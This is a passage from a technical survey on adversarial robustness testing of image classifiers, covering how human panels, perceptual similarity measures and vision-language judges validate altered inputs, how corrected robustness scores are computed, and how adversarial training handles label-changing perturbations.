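| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 (36%) | 42 of 96 (44%) | 12 of 87 (14%) |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 (12%) | 15 of 83 (18%) | 4 of 95 (4%) |
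| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 (10%) | 5 of 69 (7%) | 37 of 87 (43%) |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 (64%) | 23 of 85 (27%) | 46 of 87 (53%) |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 (60%) | 44 of 99 (44%) | 63 of 73 (86%) |

The totals include pictures on which the assessors disagreed, so these percentages are not comparable with those in Riccio and Tonella's study. They still show that the number of failures a generator produces is a poor guide to how many are usable. With house numbers, the diffusion model produced a failure from each of its 95 seeds, more than either rival, but only four were usable. When the initial changes were ten times smaller, it produced 66 failures, of which 15 were usable.

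### Leaving doubtful pairs to people

A validator can also compare the altered picture with the original, using several measures at once. Using several is sensible because each captures something different, and *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) warns that measures of naturalness may contradict one another. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) combine 13 measures in a program called HiL-TV. The measures include SSIM, an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and an estimate of how much visual information the altered picture shares with the original.

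People first label a small share of the pairs as valid or invalid, and a simple classifier learns how the 13 measurements relate to their labels. The classifier then predicts labels for the remaining pairs, and HiL-TV accepts the predictions that reach a chosen confidence threshold, such as 95%. When no remaining predictions reach the threshold, people label a random batch of the uncertain pairs and the classifier trains again on the same 13 measurements. This is active learning, in which the program chooses what people label.

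One of the two test datasets came from SmartInside AI, a company whose software detects defects in photographs of power-grid equipment. The company wanted to test its software for use in Canada, so it added rain, fog and snow to photographs from South Korea. Two trained labellers rejected distorted or illogical pictures. Company experts then checked that no defect, such as a cracked insulator, had appeared or disappeared. The other dataset contained CIFAR-10 pictures that people had labelled "car" or "not car" after seeing them for at most 200 milliseconds.

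| Dataset | Overall accuracy | Pairs labelled by people | Errors among the remaining pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 96% | 19.5% | 5.0% |
| Power grid | 99% | 43.0% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 48.8% | 7.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 82.1% | 5.6% |

The last column follows from the other two, because the accuracy figures count a pair as correct whenever people labelled it. For CIFAR-10, people had to label almost half the pairs to reach 96%, and accepting every pair without a validator would have given 80.7%. For the power grid, only 54.2% of pairs were valid, so saving four-fifths of the labelling is more impressive. However, Ghobari and colleagues had discarded about 13% of that dataset because the labellers disagreed. They also chose these settings as the best of 720 by comparing all the results with complete human labels, which a tester with new data would not have.

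With equal amounts of human labelling, HiL-TV averaged 97.0% accuracy, higher than both an autoencoder and a validator that used only the estimate of shared visual information. Ghobari and colleagues attribute part of the gain to combining measures and part to active learning. But people had already labelled many of the pairs that the classifier was unsure about, and the accuracy comparison excluded those, so HiL-TV was probably tested on easier pairs than the other two validators. People also never check pairs that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

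### Measures trained on human comparisons

DreamSim, like LPIPS, uses neural networks to estimate how similar two pictures look. Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSim*, joined the outputs of three large vision models into one vector f(x) for each picture x. The distance between two pictures is

$$D(x, \tilde x) = 1 - \cos\big(f(x), f(\tilde x)\big)$$

DreamSim was trained on the choices people made when shown a picture with two variations and asked which variation was more similar to it. Training adjusted the vision models so that the variation people chose had the smaller distance from the picture. On comparisons held back for testing, DreamSim made the same choice as people 96.16% of the time.

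That figure covers only easy comparisons. Fu and colleagues began with 100,000 sets of three pictures and kept the 20,019 on which at least six people voted and all agreed. The question was also relative, so DreamSim may predict correctly which of two altered horses looks more like the original without showing whether either is still a horse. To use it as a validator, a tester still has to find the distance at which people stop giving the seed's label.

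DreamSim has advantages over older measures. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) found that it was more consistent than LPIPS at rating two pieces of the same texture as more alike than an original and an imitation. But such measures share the weaknesses of the networks they contain. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) tested whether small changes could alter which of two pictures a measure rated as more similar to a reference. Against one version of LPIPS, three kinds of attack succeeded on 64%, 78% and 82% of samples, and the most successful changed only one pixel.

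Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, altered pictures so slightly that they looked identical to the originals, yet DreamSim placed them as far away as pictures of something else. A validator based on DreamSim would reject these harmless changes. They propose a measure whose network can never magnify a change. If δ is a change to picture x₁, they prove that

$$|D(x_1, x_2) - D(x_1+\delta, x_2)| \le \|\delta\|_2$$

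This guarantee prevents a tiny change from producing a huge distance. It also forces the measure to assign a small distance to a tiny change that turns a horse into a dog, so it protects against wrongly rejecting harmless changes but not against wrongly accepting ones that alter the label. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* reports that measures built from robust versions of CLIP, one of the models inside DreamSim, did better than LipSim even without training on human comparisons.

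### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes both pictures and text as input, so a tester can ask it what a picture shows. This avoids the main limitation of autoencoders and similarity measures, which don't produce a label. In *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of how image generators work internally, such a model followed the same instructions as human annotators. In four of the five experiments that had three annotators, the model agreed with an individual annotator about as often as two annotators agreed with each other.

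Automatic checks of picture content can also catch fairly rare failures. *T2LSC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, compared its automatic check of whether the intended subject was present with human judgements of 420 pictures. The two agreed on 95.0% of the pictures, and the check caught 61 of the 68 that people had marked as failures. High agreement alone does not show that a check catches rare failures. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), a panel of language models also agreed with people about 95% of the time but caught only 11% of the faulty sentence pairs.

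Results vary with the model and with how subtle the changes are. GPT-4o missed most of AdvPP's alterations in Fazlija and colleagues' study, but newer models can be much better at finding flaws. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) tested models and people on assessing AI-generated images, and Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate overall than the best human rater. That ability helps in judging whether a picture looks natural. For label preservation, however, people's answers are the standard, so a model that detects details people miss may predict their answers less well.

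A more serious difficulty is that the pictures given to the judge have been altered to fool a neural network. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) reports that changes of at most 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 limit, can make vision-language models describe something else. Those changes targeted the vision-language models, but a change meant for a classifier may sometimes affect the judge as well. If an altered picture of a horse makes both models answer "dog", the judge will report that the label has changed, and the tester will discard a real fault. This is more likely when the judge and the tested model belong to the same family. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) also finds that irrelevant context makes judges' verdicts less stable.

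### Calibrating and auditing a validator

To calibrate a validator, the tester first needs people to judge a random sample of inputs from the generator. Several people should judge each input by the criterion chosen for the test, with "cannot tell" as an option, and inputs they disagree about should stay in the sample. The tester then sets the threshold on one part of the sample and measures errors on another, because a threshold usually produces fewer errors on the inputs used to choose it.

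A tester choosing an automatic validator needs to know what share of unacceptable inputs it catches and what share of acceptable ones it discards. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that its validator wrongly accepted 3% of altered driving scenes and wrongly discarded 18% of the valid ones. That balance is reasonable if the generator can easily make more scenes. It is less suitable for measuring a failure rate, because the discarded scenes may be unusually difficult for the network.

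Small samples leave considerable uncertainty. If people check 100 randomly chosen inputs that the validator accepted and find nothing wrong, the true share of bad ones could still be about 3%.

After calibration, people should keep checking some of the validator's decisions, especially those close to the threshold, where mistakes are usually most common. They also need to check some confident decisions and some rejected inputs. Suppose a validator accepts 10,000 pictures, 1,000 of them close to the threshold. People check 100 from that group and find 20 unacceptable, then check 100 of the other 9,000 and find 2. The estimated number of unacceptable pictures is

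$$1{,}000 \times 0.20 + 9{,}000 \times 0.02 = 380$$

or 3.8% of those accepted. Treating the 200 checked pictures as one random sample would give 11%, because the audit deliberately chose many doubtful ones. Almost half of the estimated errors are far from the threshold, so an audit that looked only near it would miss them.

The tester should repeat the calibration for each generator. With the same threshold, DAIV agreed with people on 98% of Sinvad's handwritten digits but only 11% of DeepXplore's. Changing a generator's settings can matter as much as changing the generator. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), the share of failing digits that assessors accepted rose from 44% to 80% when the researchers kept the generator closer to typical images. The 44% figure is based on only 25 digits, but a shift that large would change how many bad inputs get past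 any validator.

A new version of the network under test is another reason to recalibrate the validator. Riccio and Tonella found in earlier work that inputs that made a high-quality network fail were more likely to be invalid than those that did so for a low-quality one. A validator that worked well enough on a weak network's failures may therefore let through a larger share of invalid inputs as the network improves.

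## Correcting a robustness score for inputs people reject

Once people have judged the altered inputs, a tester can recalculate the robustness score without the rejected ones. Bartoldson and colleagues did this for their CIFAR-10 network, which correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images under attack. Excluding the altered images judged to have lost their original label raised the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

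### How the correction works

For each of the network's 2,629 failures, the three team members and GPT-4 chose one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as high or low. The team members then labelled the unaltered versions. There was no "cannot tell" option.

An altered image counted as valid if at least two of the four people chose its original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. A single low-confidence answer was not enough because people were often right even when unsure, so some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

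This rule accepted 1,902 images and rejected 727. Bartoldson and colleagues call about 284 of the rejected images "deceptive" because most of the people agreed with the network about them. They call the other 443 or so "ambiguous", meaning that they show no object clearly. But the ambiguous group may also include some clear images. If people saw a deer and the network classified the image as a frog, the image would not meet the definition of deceptive, even if the deer was easy to see.

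The corrected score leaves the rejected images out of the total:

$$\frac{7{,}371}{10{,}000 - 727} = \frac{7{,}371}{9{,}273} = 79.49\%$$

A tester could also keep the deceptive images and give them the new labels people chose. The network's prediction matched the new label for all 284, so its score would rise slightly further, to 7,655 out of 9,557, or 80.1%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy in a similar way. On average, a person gave the original label to about 1,675 of the 2,629 images. If people would also have labeled the other 7,371 correctly, human accuracy is 9,046 out of 10,000, or 90.46%. Without the rejected images, it rises to 96.46%.

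The correction hardly changes the gap between people and the network, which is 16.8 percentage points before and 17.0 after. The network looks closer to human level mainly because it is now compared with people's estimated accuracy instead of 100%.

### The ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues also arrived at a figure near 90% without asking people. They trained networks of eight sizes on artificial images of varying number and quality, and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from the resources used to train it. For a network with P parameters trained on D images of perfect quality, one version is

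$$L = \frac{6.69}{P^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

However large P and D become, the loss stays above 0.48. To convert losses into accuracies, the team fitted a straight line to its results, which gives a ceiling of

$$1.2575 - 0.7496 \times 0.48 \approx 0.90$$

This is so close to the human figure of 90.46% that Bartoldson and colleagues infer that the ceiling is real and comes from altered images that no longer fit their labels. If so, even a network as robust as a person could not reach 100%, so they call for attacks that produce only valid images. They also conclude that networks are closer to human level than previously thought, but estimate that reaching it with current methods would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI processors.

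The match is weaker than it looks. A second formula, which treats image quality differently, has a minimum loss of 0.52, for which the same straight line gives a maximum score of about 87%. Both estimates also extrapolate far beyond the results they are based on, since the best network scored only about 74%.

Some of the human errors probably had nothing to do with the attack. People averaged about 64% accuracy on the altered images, which was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, so they must have mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals. That is around 300 images, whereas they mislabelled an average of 954 of the altered versions. The network also misclassified 632 of the 10,000 test images before any attack, and these count among its 2,629 failures. If people rejected some of these, the correction may have removed photographs that were hard to recognise even before they were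 altered.

Uncertain labels could also produce a ceiling below 100%. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) proves that no classifier can be robust at an input whose label is uncertain. According to *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), people's labels can be uncertain for more than a third of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. For many of these images, only a few of about 50 people may have disagreed, so the finding does not imply a ceiling of two-thirds. But uncertain labels could explain part of the ceiling even if no attack spoiled an image.

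### People were not the target

Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that the attack searched for changes that would fool the network, not the people who later labelled the images. The 90.46% is therefore not a robust accuracy for people. The same calculation gives GPT-4 85.31%, well above the network's 73.71%, although GPT-4 got more than half of the 2,629 images wrong. They point out that this doesn't make GPT-4 more robust than the network, because the attack didn't target GPT-4 either.

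The calculation also cannot give people a lower accuracy than the network, because it assumes they would correctly classify every image the network got right. If people were right about only 97% of those 7,371 images, their estimated accuracy would fall from 90.5% to 88.2%. Showing people a random sample of those images would have tested the assumption.

A later experiment shows how much it can matter which network an attack targets. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks gave different answers, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two answers. A network agreed with people about half the time on pictures made to target it, and 65% to 72% of the time on pictures made using the other networks.

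The average for targeted networks had to be 50%, because each person's answer matched exactly one of the two networks. One of the four networks could still have matched people much more often than the others, but none did. People were never the target in Bartoldson and colleagues' study, which gave them an advantage. The size of that advantage is unclear, because Reznik and colleagues' pictures were not small alterations of photographs.

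Their results also suggest that a higher robustness score does not show that a network's responses are more like people's. They tested 17 other robust networks that they had not used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often.

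Salvatore and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 18 CIFAR-10 networks, including one from Bartoldson and colleagues. They started with random noise and changed it until a network assigned it to a particular class with more than 90% confidence. Even with the most robust networks, most of the resulting images still looked like noise, although a few showed a recognisable horse, dog or deer. A network can therefore score fairly close to people on the benchmark and still confidently classify images that look like noise to people.

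The labellers knew CIFAR-10 and knew that an attack had altered the images, which may also have affected the results. Their instructions were to "guess a label" and to report low confidence if it was very hard to "deduce the label". Someone who saw a dog with faint traces of a horse might have worked out that the original picture showed a horse and answered "horse". People without this knowledge who were asked only what the picture showed might have rejected more images.

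### Changing the acceptance rule

The rule was fairly lenient. If one person confidently answered "horse" while the other two and GPT-4 answered "dog", the image still counted as a valid horse, and the network was marked wrong if it classified the image as a dog. If an image looked equally like both animals and all four labellers picked one at random, there would be a 69% chance of at least two "horse" answers, enough to accept the image.

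The published averages can be used to estimate the score under other rules. The three people gave roughly 300 correct labels to the rejected images. Each of these labels must have been for a different image, because two correct labels were enough for an image to be accepted. A rule that accepted an image if at least one person labelled it correctly would therefore have rejected about 425 images instead of 727.

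The averages give only a range for how many images would pass stricter rules. People gave about 4,720 correct labels to the 1,902 accepted images, and each image received at least one, so all three people must have correctly labeled between about 920 and 1,410 of them.

| Rule for accepting an altered image | Failures rejected | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 73.7% |
| At least one person right, with any confidence | About 425 | 77.0% |
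| Bartoldson and colleagues' rule | 727 | 79.5% |
| At least two of the three people right | 727 to about 1,220 | 79.5% to 84% |
| All three people right | About 1,220 to 1,710 | 84% to 89% |

The network's answers are the same in every row. Near the published result, every 100 additional rejections raise the score by almost 0.9 points. First and fourth place on RobustBench are 2.64 points apart, so about 300 changed verdicts could make up the difference. The wording of GPT-4's prompt could also change some verdicts. In a preliminary test, GPT-4 did about 5% better when the prompt mentioned that some images might have been attacked, but Bartoldson and colleagues kept a simpler prompt.

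Stricter rules always raise the score here because people checked only the failures. A rule that rejected all 2,629 failures would give the network a score of 100%. A full correction would also check the passes. Suppose people saw a different class in 3% of the 7,371 images counted as correct, or about 221. The network would be wrong about all of these, and its corrected score would fall from 79.5% to 77.1%. If people could not tell what those 221 images showed, the tester would leave them out, and the score would be 79.0%.

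### Comparing one network with another

The 727 images are also specific to one network, because an attack makes a new set of altered images for each network it tests. People may reject many more images from one set than from another. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) show this in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* with models that answer questions about pictures. To make an ordinary model call a football a cube, the attack added something like noise and left the ball's shape intact, whereas for a highly robust model it made the ball itself look more like a cube. A correction is therefore likely to raise the scores of robust networks more, and some of that increase is justified because fewer of their recorded failures are real.

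Removing the same 727 test images for every network would be unfair, though. Bartoldson and colleagues' network failed on all of them, so removing them takes away none of its correct answers. Suppose another network classified 7,400 of the 10,000 images correctly under attack, including 200 of those 727. Its original score would be 74.0%, higher than the 73.7% of Bartoldson and colleagues' network, but its corrected score would be 7,200 out of 9,273, or 77.6%, lower than their network's 79.5%. The ranking would change only because one network's failures determined which images to leave out.

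A fairer method is to have the same panel judge both networks' altered images, including the passes, under the same rule. The tester can then compare the networks on the seeds for which the panel accepted both altered versions. The tester should still report the original scores beside the corrected ones, along with the number of images the panel rejected for each network.

The tester also needs to check that the attack stayed within its limit before blaming the limit for unacceptable images. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes an attack that ran for up to 20 rounds. It measured each change from the previous round's output instead of the seed, so a limit of 8 steps became as much as 160. The attack had apparently reduced a defence's robust accuracy to almost zero. With the limit enforced, a stronger version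 of the defence kept its robust accuracy above 20% in a preliminary test.

### Since 2024

Bartoldson and colleagues' network was still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. A modified version of the network, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced that to 73.10%. The list may not reflect the best results, since the robust models Bunzel collected from it all date from 2024 or earlier. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% against AutoAttack for a network that is not on the list.

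All these scores use the original labels, and RobustBench has not adopted the correction.

There is little evidence from people outside the research teams. Fort showed a lecture audience two pictures altered within the 8/255 limit and gave them a few classes to choose from. They mostly took a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the network had. Bartoldson and colleagues put 25 of their images online as the *Human Perception Robustness Quiz*, in which visitors label each altered image and then the original. But visitors first read that such changes trick people and see the horse that became a dog, so their answers would be weak evidence even if many people took part.

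Invalid images may affect training as well as scoring. When Bartoldson and colleagues altered the same horse image with the weaker ten-step attack they used in training, the result looked like a horse, a dog or something in between. They suggest removing such images from training too, but the finding is preliminary, and they did not measure how common the problem is.

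## Using the verdicts in adversarial training

A rejected picture can distort a robustness score, and if used in adversarial training, it also changes the network. Training usually keeps the seed's label, so if the alteration has turned a horse into a deer, the network learns to label a deer as a horse.

### Four ways to use one picture

Suppose that the seed shows a horse, nine people in ten call the altered picture a deer, and the network gives "deer" a probability of 0.9 and "horse" 0.1. Classifiers usually learn from the cross-entropy loss

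$$L = -\sum_c q_c \ln p_c$$

where p_c is the probability the network gives to class c and q_c is the share of the label that the trainer assigns to it. With the old label, "horse", the loss is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. With the new label, "deer", it is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. If the trainer divides the label in proportion to the votes, the loss is 0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 2.30, or 0.33.

Training adjusts the network according to the slope of the loss, not its size. In an ordinary classifier, each training step changes the score for class c in proportion to q_c − p_c, where q_c is the target probability for that class and p_c is the predicted probability.

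| Label in training | Loss | Push on "horse" | What the network learns | Human labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old label, "horse" | 2.30 | +0.9 | To call this deer a horse | None |
| New label, "deer" | 0.11 | −0.1 | To be even surer of "deer" | Enough votes to settle on one class |
| In proportion to votes | 0.33 | 0 | To stay at 0.9 and 0.1 | Enough votes to estimate each share |
| None (picture dropped) | None | 0 | Nothing | Enough votes to reject "horse" |

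The loss of 0.33 is the lowest possible with the proportional label, because the network's probabilities already match the votes. At this step, using the proportional label therefore has the same effect as dropping the picture. If later training moves the network to 0.5 for each class, the proportional label would push "deer" back up, while a dropped picture would have no effect. Dropping also removes many of the pictures that lie between two classes, which could have helped the network learn where people place the boundary.

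Some evidence supports proportional labels. Peterson and colleagues trained networks on the full distribution of people's votes and report that this made the networks more robust to attacks. However, those votes were about unaltered photographs.

Collecting votes on the altered pictures would take far more time. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, and the attack has to alter them again on every pass because the network keeps changing. A run of 110 passes produces 5.5 million altered pictures. With ten votes on each and five seconds per vote, the voting would take about 76,000 hours, and training would have to wait for the results. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes for human votes.

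### How old labels act as noise

A picture's original label can harm training even if most people would still give that label to the altered picture. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, compare the inherited label with the distribution of labels that would be right for the picture after the change. If every alteration shifts 10% of that distribution to other classes, the effect is like mislabeling at least 10% of the training set.

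They use label noise to explain robust overfitting, in which a network's error on new pictures under attack starts to rise partway through adversarial training. In one experiment, they used a robust network to alter a fixed set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, then gave another network ordinary training on them. The second network clearly overfitted when the changes were fairly large, such as 16/255, but not on unaltered pictures or on pictures with random noise of up to 80/255, so the size of the changes cannot explain the overfitting. The result fits the label-noise explanation, but nobody asked people whether the labels had changed.

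Dong and colleagues replace the old label with a mixture of that label and the predictions of an adversarially trained network. They adjust the network's confidence and the proportions of the mixture automatically, so the method needs no human labour. It works well if the network's prediction matches what people see, as with the deer above. If people still saw a horse, the network's 0.9 for "deer" would be a mistake, and using it as a label would help to preserve that mistake. Only the old label's share of the mixture would counteract it.

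### A separate limit for each picture

Another way to avoid wrong labels is to make smaller changes to pictures that are close to another class. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) gives the example of a CIFAR-10 bird that a change of 8/255 can turn into a deer. Other pictures keep their class under much larger changes.

Their method gives every training picture its own limit, εᵢ. After about ten passes with the same limit for all pictures, the program attacks each picture with a slightly larger limit than before. If the network still gives the right label, the program chooses that limit. Otherwise it tries the previous limit, and if that fails too, it chooses a slightly smaller one. It then averages the chosen limit with the old one, so that εᵢ changes gradually:

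$$\varepsilon_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\varepsilon_i^{\text{old}} + \beta\,\varepsilon_i^{\text{chosen}}$$

If the network misclassifies a picture even without an attack, the program trains on the unaltered version.

On CIFAR-10, this raised a small network's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 83.2% to 87.3%, while its accuracy under the strongest attack fell from 42.4% to 41.2%. The gains and losses were larger on ImageNet, where a network's accuracy rose from 51.0% to 62.7% on unaltered pictures and from 50.9% to 61.5% under attacks of 4/255, but fell from 35.8% to 22.7% under attacks of 16/255.

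Here the network's own answer replaces human judgement. If the network mistakes a slightly altered bird for a deer, the program lowers the limit, whether or not people still see a bird. Training may then stop correcting a real fault. The opposite error is also possible. If the network keeps answering "bird" after the picture has become a deer, the program raises the limit further. Balaji and colleagues found that pictures with small limits often looked ambiguous, which is encouraging, but they judged this by eye.

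Some methods vary the limit for reasons other than matching human judgement. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) sets a different limit for each class to compensate for classes with few training pictures.

### Training on larger changes

Small limits leave out many larger changes that people would accept, but simply raising the limit does not work well. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) found in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* that raising the training limit from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered one standard method's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from 81.1% to 64.9%. They attribute such losses to pictures like a frog that had come to look partly like a deer but was still labeled "frog".

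The alternative, oracle-aligned adversarial training, starts with changes of up to 4/255 and gradually raises the limit to 16/255. Until the limit reaches 12/255, training proceeds as if no change affects the label. After that, it alternates between two kinds of training step.

In one kind, the program makes a large change δ̂ that may alter the label, then trims it to the current limit. It trains the network to give the trimmed picture the prediction

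$$\alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha) f(x+\hat\delta)$$

where f(x) is the network's prediction for the seed. For example, suppose the network gives "frog" 0.9 for the seed and 0.2 for the strongly altered picture. If α is 0.5, the target for "frog" is 0.55, so the network doesn't have to insist that the picture still shows a frog.

The other kind of step uses changes meant to preserve the label. The attack raises the classification loss, with a penalty on the LPIPS distance from the seed. The network learns to give the altered picture the same prediction as the seed. In both kinds of step, it also trains on the unaltered picture with its usual label.

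Addepalli and colleagues compared a large network trained this way with one trained using AWP, a leading method at the time. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was almost the same, at 85.3% for the new method and 85.4% for AWP. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the new method scored 58.0% and AWP scored 56.2%. At 16/255, they used two attacks that they considered unlikely to alter the label, and the new method scored 35.3% and AWP 30.9%.

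Treating the two kinds of change differently does not explain all of those gains. Removing both the mixed predictions and the LPIPS penalty from a smaller network's training lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 80.2% to 77.2%, but slightly raised its accuracy under one of the two attacks that made larger changes (16/255), from 31.2% to 32.0%.

People did not label the training pictures, so the method depends on LPIPS and the network's own predictions. It also assumes that changes below 12/255 are safe, although Bartoldson and colleagues later found that people rejected many pictures altered by only 8/255. The limit probably needs to depend on the picture, because Addepalli and colleagues observed that low-contrast pictures changed class under smaller alterations than high-contrast ones.

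### Training within a perceptual distance

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* replaces the pixel limit altogether. Its method, perceptual adversarial training, uses the usual min-max formula but allows any change within a fixed LPIPS distance:

$$d(x,\tilde x) = \|\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

Here φ(x) is a list of a neural network's internal activations for picture x, rescaled so that large layers do not dominate. The attack raises the classification loss, with a penalty if the distance exceeds ε. To save time during training, it skips the final step that would bring the picture back within this limit, so some training pictures are further than ε from their seeds.

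The researchers tested the method on 100 ImageNet classes with five kinds of attack, including recolouring and small spatial distortions. Their best network, which had not trained on any of these attacks, withstood all five on 32.5% of pictures, compared with 12.3% after training with a Euclidean limit and 0.5% with an ℓ∞ limit. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 72.6%, compared with 75.3% and 81.7% for the other two robust networks and 89.1% for an ordinary one.

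This advantage would not show up in the standard ℓ∞ test, so a broader defence can rank well below a narrow one on the usual leaderboard. On CIFAR-10, the version that did best against the combined attacks classified 28.7% of pictures correctly at 8/255, while ordinary ℓ∞ training reached 49.0%.

People helped only to check the distance measure. They saw two pictures for one second each and said whether the pictures were the same, not whether the label had changed.

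This may explain a disagreement over which network should supply the activations. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* favours AlexNet, an early image classifier, because its distances best matched how easily people noticed changes. Addepalli and colleagues found that distances from an adversarially trained network could separate changes that preserved the label from those that altered it, but AlexNet's could not. However, they had no labels from a human panel to confirm which changes belonged in which group.

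A robust distance would also be harder for an attack to exploit. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* recounts that researchers have used adversarial training on LPIPS itself, producing R-LPIPS.

### More recent training methods

Some researchers developing newer methods question whether a network should treat a seed and its altered version as the same thing. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with four existing methods and found that the same pictures tended to defeat all of them, and that up to 40% of altered pictures always did.

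One method gives every class a twin, called a dummy class, so a network can output "horse" or, in effect, "altered horse". During training, the label for each horse picture mixes the two classes, with more weight on "horse" for the original and on its twin for the altered version. After training, if the network outputs the twin, a program converts it back to "horse".

Wang and colleagues report better accuracy on both ordinary and attacked pictures. The twin classes may make the task easier for the network, but they do not correct the label, so the final answer for a picture that people see as a deer is still supposed to be "horse". Wang and colleagues also did not ask people how many of the pictures that always fooled the networks still showed the original class.

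Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, found that successful attacks on an adversarially trained network changed its raw class scores less than failed attacks did. They argue that training had already made the network too insensitive to changes in these pictures. They therefore add a goal that the network's internal response h should change steadily as the picture changes:

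$$\|h(x+\alpha\Delta)-h(x)\| = \alpha\|h(x+\Delta)-h(x)\|$$

Halfway through a change Δ, for instance, the network's response should have moved half as far as it will by the end. This discourages the network from ignoring the change. But training still gives the altered picture the seed's label, and the study does not test whether the steadier response matches people's judgements. Some of the pictures that fooled the network may also have been ambiguous to people.

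The original label remains standard in more recent work. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) uses it for ordinary adversarial examples, and also makes "inverse" examples, whose changes lower the loss. The network should classify an inverse example of a horse as a horse with more confidence, but the image won't necessarily look more like a horse to people.

### Do training examples have to be realistic?

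A trainer might also want to discard inputs that look unnatural or could not occur in practice. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on such inputs can still protect a model against realistic attacks, using text, network traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers) and Windows malware.

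For text, the unrealistic attack swapped characters, as in "pKorly executed comedy", and the realistic one, TextFooler, replaced words with synonyms. For botnets and malware, the unrealistic attack changed the numbers that describe the traffic or program without enforcing the rules that real examples follow. The table shows accuracy under the realistic attack.

| Task | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
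|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on unrealistic examples gave full protection against the botnet attack, some protection for text and almost none for malware. Unrealistic examples can be much faster to make. An unrealistic malware example took 0.002 seconds, compared with about 45 seconds for a realistic one. But training on up to four times as many unrealistic examples brought no further benefit for text or malware.

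Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that unrealistic examples help when they change the model's input in a similar direction and by a similar amount to realistic ones. This fits the malware result, where realistic and unrealistic changes had little in common. It does not explain why unrealistic examples helped more in botnet detection than in text classification, since the directions were about equally similar in both and the sizes matched better for text. The difference may instead arise because TextFooler's examples were more varied than the character swaps, while both botnet attacks mainly changed the same feature, the amount of data sent through one port.

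The researchers classed TextFooler as "realistic" because of how it works, not because people had approved its output. Morris and colleagues had found people undecided about whether its changes preserved meaning. An unrealistic text can also keep its label. For example, "pKorly executed comedy" is still a negative review. Trainers should therefore judge realism and label correctness separately, because an odd-looking input with the right label may be useful, and a wrong label teaches the model a mistake even if the input looks natural.

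### Pictures that make robust networks disagree

Adversarial training controls a network's answers only near its training pictures. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures to make robust ImageNet classifiers disagree, and these lie further from the training pictures. They paired four classifiers in all six possible ways and, for each pairing, kept three pictures for each of 56 ordered pairs of classes.

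Ten of the 60 participants judged each picture, without a time limit, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. On the pictures that targeted a classifier, its answers matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, depending on the classifier. The majority choice of the other nine people matched each person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so inconsistent human answers don't fully explain the classifiers' poor results. Even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers did no better than chance.

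Although the four scores had to average 50%, a single classifier could have scored much higher. Reznik and colleagues simulated human choices from one classifier's predictions at a time, with realistic variation between people. That classifier matched the simulated choices at least 85.5% of the time on pictures that targeted it. The near-chance results therefore show that none of the four classifiers had boundaries close to people's.

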